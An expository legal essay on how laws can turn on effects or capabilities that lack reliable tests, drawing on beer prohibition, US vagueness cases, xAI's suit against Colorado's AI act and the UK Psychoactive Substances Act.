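# Regulating by effects or capabilities that cannot yet be reliably measured

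## How a law can turn on an effect or a capability

Most laws apply to a thing because of what it is, what it contains or what somebody does with it. Some apply because of what it does or could do, such as laws on drinks that intoxicate, chemicals that cause cancer or computer programs that could help someone build a weapon. A legal rule's trigger is the fact that must be present before the rule applies. An effect is a change that a thing causes in people or in the world, while a capability is what the thing could do under some conditions, even if it never does. American legislatures were using effects and capabilities as triggers by the 1880s, often with no dependable way to test for them, and critics have long argued that such laws cannot work. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Some AI rules are triggered by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (its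 training compute), and others, including a 2026 bill on superintelligence, by the capability itself.

### Five ways to write a law about beer

In the decades before the United States banned alcohol nationwide, laws on beer used nearly every kind of trigger, and the U.S. Supreme Court catalogued many of them in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920). The simplest kind of law names the product, as Arizona's constitution did when it listed beer among its prohibited drinks. The state's courts held that the ban covered beer whether or not it could make anyone drunk. A law can also name an input, as the War-Time Prohibition Act of 1918 did when it barred brewers from using grain, fruit or any other food product to make beer.

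Alabama's statute of 1907 ended its list of banned drinks with a capability, covering other beverages "which if drunk to excess will produce intoxication". An unopened bottle can meet that description. A law based on the effect depends on the drinker's condition. An offence of being drunk in public, for example, applies only once someone is drunk. Legislators do not always distinguish the two. West Virginia's code of 1931, as the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it in a later liquor case, covered all liquids "which will produce intoxication". The state applied this to liquor on sale, before anyone had drunk it, so in practice the test was a capability, even though the wording seems to describe an effect.

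A law can turn on risk, which depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. The U.S. Code's *Hazardous Substances* chapter, which governs warning labels on household products, is an example. It covers a toxic or corrosive product if the product "may cause substantial personal injury or substantial illness" in ordinary or foreseeable use, including when a child swallows it. A similar beer law would cover any beer that may cause serious injury in ordinary drinking.

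### Rules and standards

A legislature must also decide how much detail to settle in advance. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes a rule as a fixed legal result that follows from one or more "triggering facts". His example is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where the driver's speed is the only fact that matters. An instruction to drive safely is a standard, and what it requires depends on the road and the weather. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers supply the detail of a rule when they issue it, while adjudicators supply the detail of a standard after people have acted. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. A rule also catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct,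 such as driving dangerously at 50 miles per hour.

A law can use an effect or a capability as either a standard or a rule. Kansas banned "intoxicating liquors" in 1881, and its courts had the jury decide in each case whether the drink was intoxicating, which made the word a standard. The hazardous-substances chapter of the U.S. Code turns a similar property into a rule. Under one branch of its definition, a substance is "highly toxic" if a single oral dose of 50 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight kills, within fourteen days, at least half of a group of ten or more white rats weighing between 200 and 300 grams each. Data on human experience take precedence if they contradict the rat results, so the rat test serves as evidence of danger to people and can be wrong.

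### Why a property can resist measurement

The complaint that nobody can measure a property covers several different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes people have no agreed concept to measure, and better measurement would not help. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, commentators pointed out that the law technically covered automatic collision avoidance and other aids already common in new cars, and the legislature had to repeal it and start again.

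In other cases the concept is clear but no test for it exists. Everyone understands the question of whether a man who fired a gun meant to kill, but no instrument can measure his intent.

A test may exist but be wrong too often for a law to rely on it. Psychiatrists can assess whether a patient is likely to be dangerous, but their predictions are fallible enough that the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), doubted whether a state could ever prove likely dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt.

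Some tests can show that a property is present but never that it is absent. Under the U.S. Code, a household substance is "toxic" if it "has the capacity to produce personal injury or illness" when someone swallows it, inhales it or absorbs it through the skin. One clear poisoning is enough to show that a substance is toxic. It could still be toxic after a thousand people have used it unharmed, because someone more sensitive, or someone exposed to a larger dose, might be injured. Capabilities are prone to this problem because they concern what would happen under conditions that nobody may have tried yet.

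Finally, the property may not appear until after the decision is due. The same chapter defines a "strong sensitizer" as a substance causing a hypersensitivity that "becomes evident on reapplication", so the first use does not reveal it. Similarly, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, another Institute for Law & AI paper, notes that developers generally cannot measure an AI model's capabilities until they have trained it. Those measurements therefore come in time for a rule about releasing the model but too late for a rule about whether to train it.

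### Not knowing what a word means, and not being able to prove that it applies

The problem in the Nevada case was vagueness, which is lawyers' term for uncertainty about what the trigger is, as opposed to difficulty in proving that it is present. American courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague. The remedy is usually better drafting, and better measurement does little to help. In 2010 the U.S. Department of Energy defined "small electric motor", a term in an energy-efficiency statute, to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of between 1 and 3 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of "small", not about horsepower, which anyone can measure. In 2011 the court upheld the Department's definition, finding the statute ambiguous and the Department's reading reasonable.

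Jacob Ruppert, the brewer who brought the 1920 case, had the opposite problem. His beer contained between 0.5 and about 3.4 per cent alcohol by volume, and he said it was not intoxicating. Most people know roughly what "intoxicating" means, but deciding whether the word applied to this beer required evidence about its effect on drinkers.

The two problems are harder to separate in court than in theory. Suppose Ruppert and the government had watched the same hundred people drink his beer and agreed on how it affected each of them. They could still have disagreed about whether mild light-headedness counts as intoxication. Effects usually come in degrees, so a dispute about proof often includes a smaller dispute about meaning. A better test won't settle the dispute about meaning until someone decides what degree of the effect matters.

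### Who must prove it, and how surely

Courts routinely decide cases on incomplete evidence. One way they do this is by placing the burden of proof on one side, which must establish a fact and loses if the fact stays unknown. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008), which concerned taking children into care, Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1". A court may not find that something might have happened, so the burden of proof resolves any remaining doubt. Under an Indiana liquor statute of 1881, the state had to prove that the beer a defendant sold was either a malt liquor or in fact intoxicating, and a jury that could not decide had to acquit. If the statute had made the seller prove the beer harmless, he would have lost on the same evidence.

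The standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Addington* described three levels. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), and the parties share the risk of error about equally. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which puts nearly all of that risk on society. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as fraud and deportation. English civil courts have fewer levels. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reports that in *In re B* Baroness Hale held that the simple balance of probabilities governs care proceedings however serious the allegation, and that the Lords required any prediction of future harm to rest on a proven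 past event.

When the only available test is poor, a court can adjust the standard of proof, as the Court did in *Addington*. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill and contested only whether he was probably dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he was, and he argued that the state should have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Court refused, because a burden that psychiatry could not meet would have blocked commitment for many people who needed treatment. It also found a preponderance of the evidence too weak a basis for taking away someone's liberty. It let the law stand but required clear and convincing evidence, a standard that psychiatric testimony had some chance of meeting.

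The Court stressed that commitment is not punishment, and that doctors and family would have continuing opportunities to correct a mistake. But a state that wants to imprison someone for selling a product with a forbidden effect cannot lower the standard in the same way.

Courts establish facts that no instrument records, even at the highest standard of proof. Prosecutors prove intent beyond reasonable doubt from what the accused said, bought, hid or did next. Juries in civil cases find negligence by comparing what a defendant did with what a careful person would have done. Defenders of effect-based laws rely heavily on these examples, which do show that a fact can be proved in court without being measured by an instrument. But the examples apply less well to capabilities. In *Addington* the Court said that the reasonable-doubt standard works in criminal law because it addresses "specific,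 knowable facts", whereas dangerousness depends on experts' interpretation of the facts. A person either had or lacked an intent at a past moment, and jurors have spent their lives judging other people's intentions. A capability concerns what would happen in circumstances that may never have arisen, and jurors have no comparable experience with a new chemical or an AI model.

### The measurability objection

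The case against laws of this kind comes down to a short argument, the measurability objection:

1. A rule works only if the people it binds and the people who enforce it can tell what it covers.
2. They can tell only if they have a reliable test, meaning a procedure that gives the same answer when repeated and has a known rate of error that is acceptable for the decision at hand.
3. For the effect or capability in question, no such test exists.

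*Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* contains an early judicial version of the argument that a law cannot work if it turns on an effect that must be proved in each case. After surveying the liquor laws of 48 states, the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that legislatures and courts nearly everywhere "deemed" it "impossible to effectively enforce" a liquor law if each case depended on whether the particular drink was intoxicating. Forty-two states treated any malt liquor with more than 2 per cent alcohol as intoxicating as a matter of law, and only two let a defendant dispute the point for a drink that the statute named. Kansas had left the question to juries in 1881 but stopped doing so in 1909. The survey is good evidence of what lawmakers believed after decades of trying, but weaker evidence that enforcement had failed, because the Court counted statutes and rulings and gave no figures on lost prosecutions.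 The Court also hedged, adding that the record at least gave Congress reasonable ground for the same conclusion.

The first premise has respectable modern support. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* holds that nobody can effectively enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without "some way to determine whether a given product falls within the regulated category". A critic can reply that a rule may be useful even if its scope stays uncertain. The Sherman Act, the founding statute of American antitrust law, simply declares combinations in restraint of trade illegal, and firms have operated under it since 1890 despite its uncertain scope. Uncertainty also makes people cautious. The paper rightly counts such overcompliance as a drawback, but a legislature worried about a grave harm may be willing to accept it.

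The second premise requires much more than the first. "Some way to determine" could be a jury, an expert agency or a duty on the manufacturer to investigate, and none of these is a reliable test in the sense above. How reliable a test must be also depends on the legal consequences of its result. Evidence that a property is present with a four-in-five probability meets the balance-of-probabilities standard but is far too weak for a criminal conviction. So a defender of the law can accept that the available tests are poor and still argue over the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the penalty.

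The third premise can be disputed on factual grounds, but the replies may succeed for only some products. People already knew that whisky intoxicates, so the litigation was about weak beer. A test that can confirm an effect or capability but not rule it out will still catch some products, and a test that does not exist when a law passes may exist ten years later.

A legislature can also accept the whole argument and change what triggers the law. Congress did so in October 1919, when the Volstead Act redefined the drinks covered by wartime prohibition as those containing at least 0.5 per cent alcohol by volume. Alcohol content served as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property a law is really about, and a chemical test could now show whether a drink was covered. The Court held, against Ruppert, that it no longer mattered whether his beer could make anyone drunk.

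## Whether a definition without a test gives fair notice

The first premise of the measurability objection, that people must be able to tell what a rule covers, resembles two demands of American constitutional law. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the federal government and the states, respectively, from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts have long held that punishment under a vague law violates this guarantee. A law must therefore give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits. It must also limit the discretion of police, prosecutors and judges, so that they cannot punish whomever they choose. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes a classic test from a 1926 case, under which a law is too vague when people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

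In some of the best-known cases, no measurement could have settled what the law prohibited. In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". A police officer could observe everything the group did and still not know whether it was breaking the law, because the ordinance did not specify whose annoyance counted. A year later the Court struck down a Jacksonville vagrancy ordinance that covered much normally innocent activity and left the police almost free to arrest whomever they liked.

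### Why business rules get more leeway

Courts require some laws to be clearer than others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to an Illinois village's ordinance that required a licence to sell anything designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and other smoking accessories had sued before the village enforced the ordinance against it. The Court explained that a law regulating business can be less precise because firms plan ahead, can read the relevant rules before they act and can often ask the authorities to clarify them. A law with civil penalties can also be less precise than one with criminal penalties, because the consequences of misreading it are less severe. A law that might inhibit free speech or another constitutional right has to be clearer.

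A requirement of knowledge, which lawyers call scienter, also helps give fair notice. A shopkeeper who breaks the law only if he knowingly sells pipes for drug use can hardly claim he had no warning. The Court made the same point in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned the federal law on chemical imitations of banned drugs. But when a law regulates effects or capabilities, a manufacturer who never tests a product may never learn what it does, and so may lack the knowledge needed for a conviction. A legislature can respond by punishing recklessness as well as knowledge, or by requiring the manufacturer to investigate.

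### Facts that are clear but hard to prove

The case that bears most directly on laws without a test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008), which concerned an offence Congress had created in 2003. In 2002 the Court had held that Congress could not ban sexual images of children as child pornography if no real child was involved in making them, unless the images were also obscene. Congress feared that prosecutors would find it nearly impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child and not a computer-generated one. The new offence of offering or requesting such material therefore depended partly on the speaker's state of mind, and prosecutors did not have to prove anything about the picture. It covered anyone who knowingly made an offer or request in a way that reflected a belief that the material was illegal, or that was meant to make someone else believe it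 was.

A federal appeals court struck the new offence down, partly because it left the public with "no objective measure to which behavior can be conformed". The judges imagined a proud grandparent, a tasteless joker and a child molester each e-mailing the same photograph of toddlers asleep in their pyjamas, and feared that prosecutors could charge all three. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia, writing for seven of the nine justices, replied that no reasonable jury could convict on those facts alone. The more basic error, he wrote, was to think that being able to imagine close cases makes a statute vague, since close cases arise under almost any statute. Difficulty in proving an incriminating fact is a matter for the standard of proof, whereas vagueness comes from "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". A person either held a belief or did not, however hard that is to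 find out, but whether conduct was "annoying" depends on who is judging. The two dissenters objected on free-speech grounds.

*Williams* undercuts one reading of the first premise. Due process requires that people be able to tell what a rule covers in the sense of knowing which fact matters, but not in the sense of being able to establish that fact in every case.

*Williams* was easier than most disputes about effects and capabilities, because a defendant knows what he believes, and only the jury had to infer it from his words and conduct. A brewer with a 3 per cent beer, or a developer with a new AI model, may know no more about the decisive fact than the prosecutor does. They can learn from the law which fact matters, but it may still be unfair to punish them for a fact they could not have discovered. The Court did not have to face this problem in *Williams*, because it read "knowingly"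 at the head of the provision as applying to every part of the offence.

### A duty that depended on whether a fetus "may be viable"

Pennsylvania's Abortion Control Act of 1974 also imposed a duty that depended on a capability, but the Court read it as having no such protection. The Act defined "viable" as "the capability of a fetus to live outside the mother's womb", even if only with artificial aid. A doctor performing an abortion had to decide whether the fetus was viable. If it was, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable", the doctor had to use the method that gave it the best chance of coming out alive, unless the woman's life or health made a different method necessary. A doctor who failed in this duty faced the same criminal liability as if the child had been meant to be born.

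No reliable test of fetal viability existed. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account of the evidence in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), doctors estimated the fetus's age from the woman's account of her menstrual history and its weight from an inexact estimate of the size of the uterus, then allowed for her health and the quality of the hospital. They also disagreed about what counted as viable. One doctor called a fetus viable if it had a 5 per cent chance of survival, "certainly at least two to three percent". Two others put the figure at 10 per cent, and a fourth thought it misleading to focus on a number.

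The Court struck the duty down by six votes to three, mainly because of two ambiguities in the wording. It was unclear whether "sufficient reason" was to be judged by the attending doctor or by the profession at large, whose best hospitals had skills and equipment that an ordinary practitioner lacked. It was also unclear what "may be viable" added. Pennsylvania argued that the phrase acknowledged that viability is a matter of probability. The Court answered that the Act had already defined "viable", so "may be viable" had to mean something else, perhaps some earlier stage of pregnancy.

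Both ambiguities were more dangerous because the Act lacked a scienter requirement for judging viability. Pennsylvania's homicide law required some fault in causing a death, but the Court found no requirement that a doctor be at fault in misjudging viability, so an honest mistake could lead to a conviction. The Court called the Act little more than "a trap for those who act in good faith", and thought the danger especially acute because experts were likely to disagree about viability in a given case. The lack of a reliable test therefore counted against the statute by making the problems of unclear wording and liability without fault worse.

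The U.S. Supreme Court did not object to viability itself as a trigger. In 1976 it had upheld a Missouri statute's definition of viability as the stage when life "may be continued indefinitely outside the womb", with or without artificial support, and had left the judgement in each case to the attending doctor. *Colautti* reaffirmed this approach. The ruling did not cover Pennsylvania's separate ban on most abortions after viability, which used the plain word "viable".

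Justice White, dissenting in *Colautti*, thought the majority was straining to distinguish Pennsylvania's statute from Missouri's. Missouri's definition also contained the word "may", and in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion, the Court itself had described a viable fetus as "potentially able" to live outside the womb. White also read Pennsylvania's homicide law as excusing a reasonable mistake. This point about scienter is strong, since no Pennsylvania court had yet interpreted the provision. The majority had the better argument on the wording, because Missouri used "may" once, within a single definition, while Pennsylvania put "is viable" and "may be viable" side by side and attached a duty to each. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, and a future court might read *Colautti* narrowly as a product of the abortion cases.

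The drafters could have cured these defects without any better test of viability. They could have used the one defined term throughout, relied on the attending doctor's honest judgement, and punished only doctors who acted recklessly or in bad faith. They could also have stated the chance of survival that counted. Doctors would still have had to estimate it, but they would all have been estimating the same thing. The Act also had a defect unrelated to viability, which was that it left doctors unsure whether they could put the woman's health first or had to trade some of it for a better chance of fetal survival. The Court held that part void as well.

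### The risk posed by an imagined crime

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a harder case for defenders of a capability trigger, because the law there was vague partly for lack of any way to estimate its trigger. The Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984 imposes at least fifteen years in prison on a felon caught with a gun who already has three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Samuel Johnson had an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, which the government said was a violent felony under the added clause.

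Earlier rulings required judges to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and judge how risky it was, rather than ask what Johnson had done with the shotgun. Scalia, again writing for the Court, found that this left judges unsure how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough. He quoted a lower-court judge who had wondered whether to find the ordinary case through statistics, a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct. In a 2007 case on attempted burglary, the majority had imagined a homeowner giving chase and a violent encounter, while the dissent had imagined a shout from a window and the burglar running away. No evidence could show which picture was right, because the ordinary attempted burglary was hypothetical. The four crimes named in the law also differed too much from one another to set the level of risk. Scalia allowed that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone,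 but held that together they were too much for a law that sends people to prison for fifteen years or more.

The government warned that dozens of other criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk". The Court said those laws were generally constitutional because they apply an imprecise standard to what a defendant did on a particular occasion. Scalia quoted a 1913 antitrust case in which the Court had said that a man's fate often depends on "his estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

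A capability has something in common with both kinds of risk. People can examine a bottle of beer or an AI model and try it out, which they cannot do with an imagined burglary. But what a thing can do depends on the conditions, and if the law does not state them, a judge has to imagine them. The Court had this difficulty with the shotgun, because it could not tell whether the clause concerned only the risk that the gun would go off by accident or also the chance that its owner would later use it in a crime. A law on AI models that could help someone build a weapon would raise similar questions about who is asking for help and what skill and equipment that person has. The drafter can answer these questions in the text, as Congress did in its definition of "highly toxic".

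Experience also counted against the clause. The Court had decided four cases about it since 2007 and had needed a different makeshift test for each of the three that turned on the level of risk. Lower courts disagreed about the results, which happens under clear laws too, but they also disagreed about which question to ask. In conspiracy cases, for example, some judges considered only the danger of the agreement itself, while others included the chance that the conspirators would carry out the crime. The same distinction can help diagnose vagueness in other laws. Two juries may reach different verdicts on the same beer because of the evidence alone, but if one asks whether the beer would affect a habitual drinker and the other whether it would affect someone who had never drunk alcohol, the legislature has not made clear which drinker it meant.

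The Court struck down the clause even though it clearly covered some crimes. Scalia pointed out that the Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been both. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court had said that a business challenging a whole law had to show that it was vague in all its applications, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the *Johnson* majority appeared to reject that standard. A legislature therefore cannot count on a court upholding an unclear definition of intoxicating liquor just because it clearly covers whisky.

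Congress could have named more crimes in the 1984 Act, and the Court left the four named ones untouched. Congress could also have made the prison sentence depend on how dangerously the defendant had behaved in the earlier crimes. Justice Alito, in dissent, wanted to read the clause that way. The majority refused because the Act refers to a person's convictions and because the records of an old guilty plea may not show what the defendant did. Writing the law this way would have replaced a vague criterion with a clear one. It would often be hard to prove that the clear criterion was met, but *Williams* allows that.

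Civil laws can fail for the same reasons. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clause used in deportation cases because it had the same two defects. Deportation is formally a civil matter, but its consequences can be as severe as a prison sentence, so a legislature cannot rely on the civil label alone to make courts tolerate more vagueness.

### Foreseeability in Europe

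European human-rights law reaches similar results through different reasoning. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing anyone for an act that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has inferred from this that a criminal law must let people foresee, with legal advice if necessary, which acts will make them liable.

*Cantoni v. France* (1996) applied this to a definition based partly on function. French law gave pharmacists a near-monopoly on selling medicinal products. It defined these as products presented as able to cure or prevent disease, or as products that could be given to people or animals to diagnose illness or to restore, correct or modify bodily functions. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptics, and the French courts convicted him of selling medicines unlawfully. He argued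 that the definition was too imprecise, and lower courts had disagreed about such products.

The European Court found no violation. It accepted that any general definition leaves doubtful cases, and held that this is allowed if the law is clear in the large majority of cases. It also expected people who run a business to assess the risks of what they do with special care. With proper advice, Cantoni would have seen from the decisions of France's highest criminal court that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

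That reasoning resembles the leeway American law gives business rules, and it suits a seller who is unsure about the law. A lawyer can explain how courts have classified vitamin C, but not what an untested substance does to the body. If the duty to take care includes finding that out, as it sensibly might for a manufacturer, the seller needs laboratory tests as well as legal advice. Where no test could settle the question, *Cantoni* offers much less support for a conviction.

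### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law

In 2026 the same doctrine came up in a dispute over an AI law triggered by an effect. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, concerned "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It required developers of these systems, and businesses using them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as a condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

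xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarises the claims. On vagueness, xAI argued that the act failed to define adequately "algorithmic discrimination", "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care", among other terms. It said that developers therefore lacked fair notice and that the state attorney general had almost unlimited discretion. The company also brought claims based on free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection.

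The vagueness claim looks stronger on some points than others under the older cases. Courts have applied "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, for well over a century. A lender or employer can often calculate a difference in outcomes between groups from its own records. The developer may have no access to those records, but that is a problem of proof. The act was less clear about how large a difference had to be, although the word "unlawful" tied the answer to existing discrimination law. The court would probably also allow the act some leeway as a civil rule for businesses, unless xAI persuaded it that the act restricted speech. Even then, the Constitution does not require "perfect clarity", as the Court repeated in *Williams*.

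When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in 2024, he objected that it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", according to The Colorado Sun. His concern was close to the one about scienter in *Colautti*. But Colorado's developers were better protected than Pennsylvania's doctors, because their core duty was to take reasonable care, and a developer that had done so could defend itself even if discrimination followed.

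No court had ruled on the vagueness claim by mid-June 2026. The U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, and the court allowed it, but the Department argued only that the act violated equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI then agreed to wait until the attorney general finished writing rules before asking for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block the act while the case continued. On 14 May Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reported in June that a magistrate judge's order still barred enforcement until the court ruled on the injunction.

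The new statute avoids much of the dispute by changing what triggers a business's duties. It applies to businesses that use automated technology in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. They must tell consumers beforehand and, if the outcome is adverse, give an explanation and a chance to appeal. A bank can usually tell whether it uses software to help decide on loans, whereas under the 2024 act it also had to consider how the software's decisions affected different groups. Existing state and federal discrimination laws still cover those effects.

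xAI's other suit, against a California law on disclosing training data, had gone further by April 2026. A federal district court had refused a preliminary injunction, and the company had appealed. Neither that law nor Colorado's is triggered by what a model is capable of doing, so even a final ruling in both cases would leave open whether a definition based on an AI model's capabilities gives fair notice.

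## Drug laws that define a substance by its effect on the mind

The second premise of the measurability objection is that people can tell what a law covers only if they have a reliable test. The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 seriously challenges that premise. While Parliament was considering the bill, the government's own scientific advisers warned that nobody could conclusively prove a substance was psychoactive. Offenders face up to seven years in prison, so prosecutors have to prove psychoactivity to the criminal standard.

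Section 2 of the Act covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has such an effect if it changes a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Because the test is capability, a prosecutor need not show that anyone took the seized drugs. The definition alone would cover coffee and beer, so a schedule exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and drugs that older laws already control. It is an offence under the Act to make, supply, import or export the remaining substances. Possessing them for personal use is an offence only in prisons and similar institutions.

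### Why Parliament stopped relying on lists

The older law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, lists drugs by name or chemical family. To add one, the government needs evidence of harm from its statutory scientific advisers, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), and then the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The ACMD's *Definitions for Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015) put the resulting delay at six to twelve months, although temporary orders had shortened it for some drugs. More than 100 new substances were appearing in Europe each year, and shops sold them openly as "legal highs", often in packets labelled as plant food. When the government banned one compound, chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result. A government-appointed expert panel recommended a general ban on distributing new psychoactive substances, an approach Ireland had already taken.

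A definition based on effect covers a new molecule as soon as a chemist makes it, but it gives the prosecution more to prove. When a law lists the substances it controls, a laboratory only has to identify the chemical, which is routine. Under the 2016 Act, the prosecution must also show that the chemical can affect a person's mind.

### The advisers and the Home Secretary

*Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015), a letter from the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) to the Home Secretary, Theresa May, dated 2 July 2015, supported the aim of the bill but listed eight concerns. One was that psychoactivity "cannot be unequivocally proven". The ACMD said the only definitive evidence was human experience, which is usually undocumented. Most psychoactive drugs work through a small number of similar mechanisms, and laboratory tests outside the body (in vitro tests) can show whether a new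 compound acts on one of them. But the ACMD warned that "such proxy measures may not stand up in a court of law".

Several of their other concerns were about the bill's breadth. It had dropped the word "novel" and did not require a substance to be harmful, so it might criminalize people selling harmless or even helpful herbal products. A perfect test of psychoactivity would not have resolved this concern, because a harmless herb can be psychoactive.

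On 17 August the ACMD proposed a narrower definition. It would have covered synthetic compounds that could produce a response in the central nervous system, or whose response in vitro was "identical or pharmacologically similar" to that of a drug on the 1971 list. The advisers conceded that this would miss a few natural products and suggested adding those to the list. They also recommended limiting the law to substances that might threaten public health as much as internationally banned drugs do.

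May met them in September and said the bill would cover all psychoactive substances, including natural ones. In its final advice of 23 October, the ACMD (2015) therefore concentrated on making the definition easier to prove. It wanted section 2 to refer to in vitro results "qualitatively identical" to those of a controlled drug, meaning that the new substance acts on the same target in the body. It also wanted a list of example classes, such as stimulants, hallucinogens and substances that act through the opioid system. The two sides agreed that the statute did not need to describe testing methods comprehensively.

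This proposal would have dealt with the worry the advisers raised in July, because a court could hardly reject a proxy that Parliament had written into the definition. But it would also have given the proxy's mistakes legal force, so a compound that acts on the right target in a dish but never reaches the brain might have counted as psychoactive in law.

May refused on 27 October. Her reply, the Home Office's *Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015), argued that legislation should be "technology-neutral" and that the tests belonged in a separate forensic strategy, which officials could update as drugs and science changed. She wrote that setting out how to prove an offence would be highly unusual for a statute, and that the 1971 Act specified no tests. She feared that criteria in the text would help manufacturers design products to avoid them, and that an incomplete list of examples would create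 doubt about anything not listed.

She had separate reasons for rejecting the August proposals. Experts would disagree about what was "similar", as they had in the United States. Her officials also believed that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) and alkyl nitrites (inhaled drugs known as poppers) were not pharmacologically similar to any controlled drug, so the narrower wording might miss both. There was also little data on the harm most new substances caused, and New Zealand, which had set up a scheme to approve low-risk products, had found it hard to agree on a threshold for harm.

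May claimed that the evidence would satisfy a criminal court, not that science could settle every case, and the ACMD itself thought the draft strategy reflected the best available science. Leaving the tests out of the statute also let prosecutors use evidence from human users where it existed, an advantage neither side stressed. But none of the letters gave an error rate for the laboratory tests, so nobody had shown that they were reliable in the strict sense. The advisers' question about how a court would view the tests could not be answered until a case went to trial.

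### Proving what a chemical can do

The forensic strategy came out with the Home Office's *Circular 004/2016* (2016) on 20 May, six days before the Act took effect. Mind Hacks' *The science of the Psychoactive Drugs Act* (2016), a critical blog post, describes the tests. A laboratory adds the substance to cells that carry receptors, the proteins through which the brain's chemical messengers act, and checks whether it binds to and activates them. The strategy names six targets, each linked to a familiar group of drugs. They include the CB1 receptor (cannabis), the mu-opioid receptor (heroin) and the transporters affected by cocaine and MDMA.

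A graph of receptor activity does not prove the offence by itself. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Psychoactive Substances* (2023), its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the police need four statements:

1. A forensic laboratory identifies the chemical in the seized product.
2. A technician reports how that chemical performed in the receptor tests.
3. The technical director of the testing laboratory describes the conditions and quality standards of the work.
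4. An expert witness explains why the results show that the chemical can have a psychoactive effect.

The second and third statements concern the chemical rather than the particular packet, so prosecutors can use the same test results in later cases. Cases involving an untested compound take longer, and under the guidance, prosecutors should not bring an ordinary charge until the evidence is complete. Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, now runs the programme and reported that it could still have new substances tested in 2021–22.

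Mind Hacks objects that the tests miss some psychoactive drugs and wrongly flag others. Salvia divinorum is strongly hallucinogenic but works through the kappa-opioid receptor, which is not among the six. Epinastine, a drug in eye drops, strongly activates one of the six in the laboratory but has no psychoactive effect because it does not cross from the blood into the brain. Acamprosate, a treatment for alcoholism, activates another, though doctors do not usually consider it psychoactive.

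These examples would undermine the law if it made the receptor test decisive, as the ACMD's wording might have done. Under the Act as passed, a prosecutor could prove salvia's effect from the experience of people who have used it, and an expert could tell a jury why epinastine does not affect the mind. Proof is harder for a new molecule that nobody is known to have taken. An expert who does not know whether it reaches the brain has to base an opinion on its resemblance to other drugs, which leaves the defence room to raise a reasonable doubt.

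The other elements of each offence also limit the damage from a false positive. Someone who sells an industrial chemical that happens to activate a receptor commits no offence unless they know that buyers are likely to consume it for its psychoactive effects, or are reckless about that. Possession with intent to supply also requires that the accused know or suspect that the substance is psychoactive.

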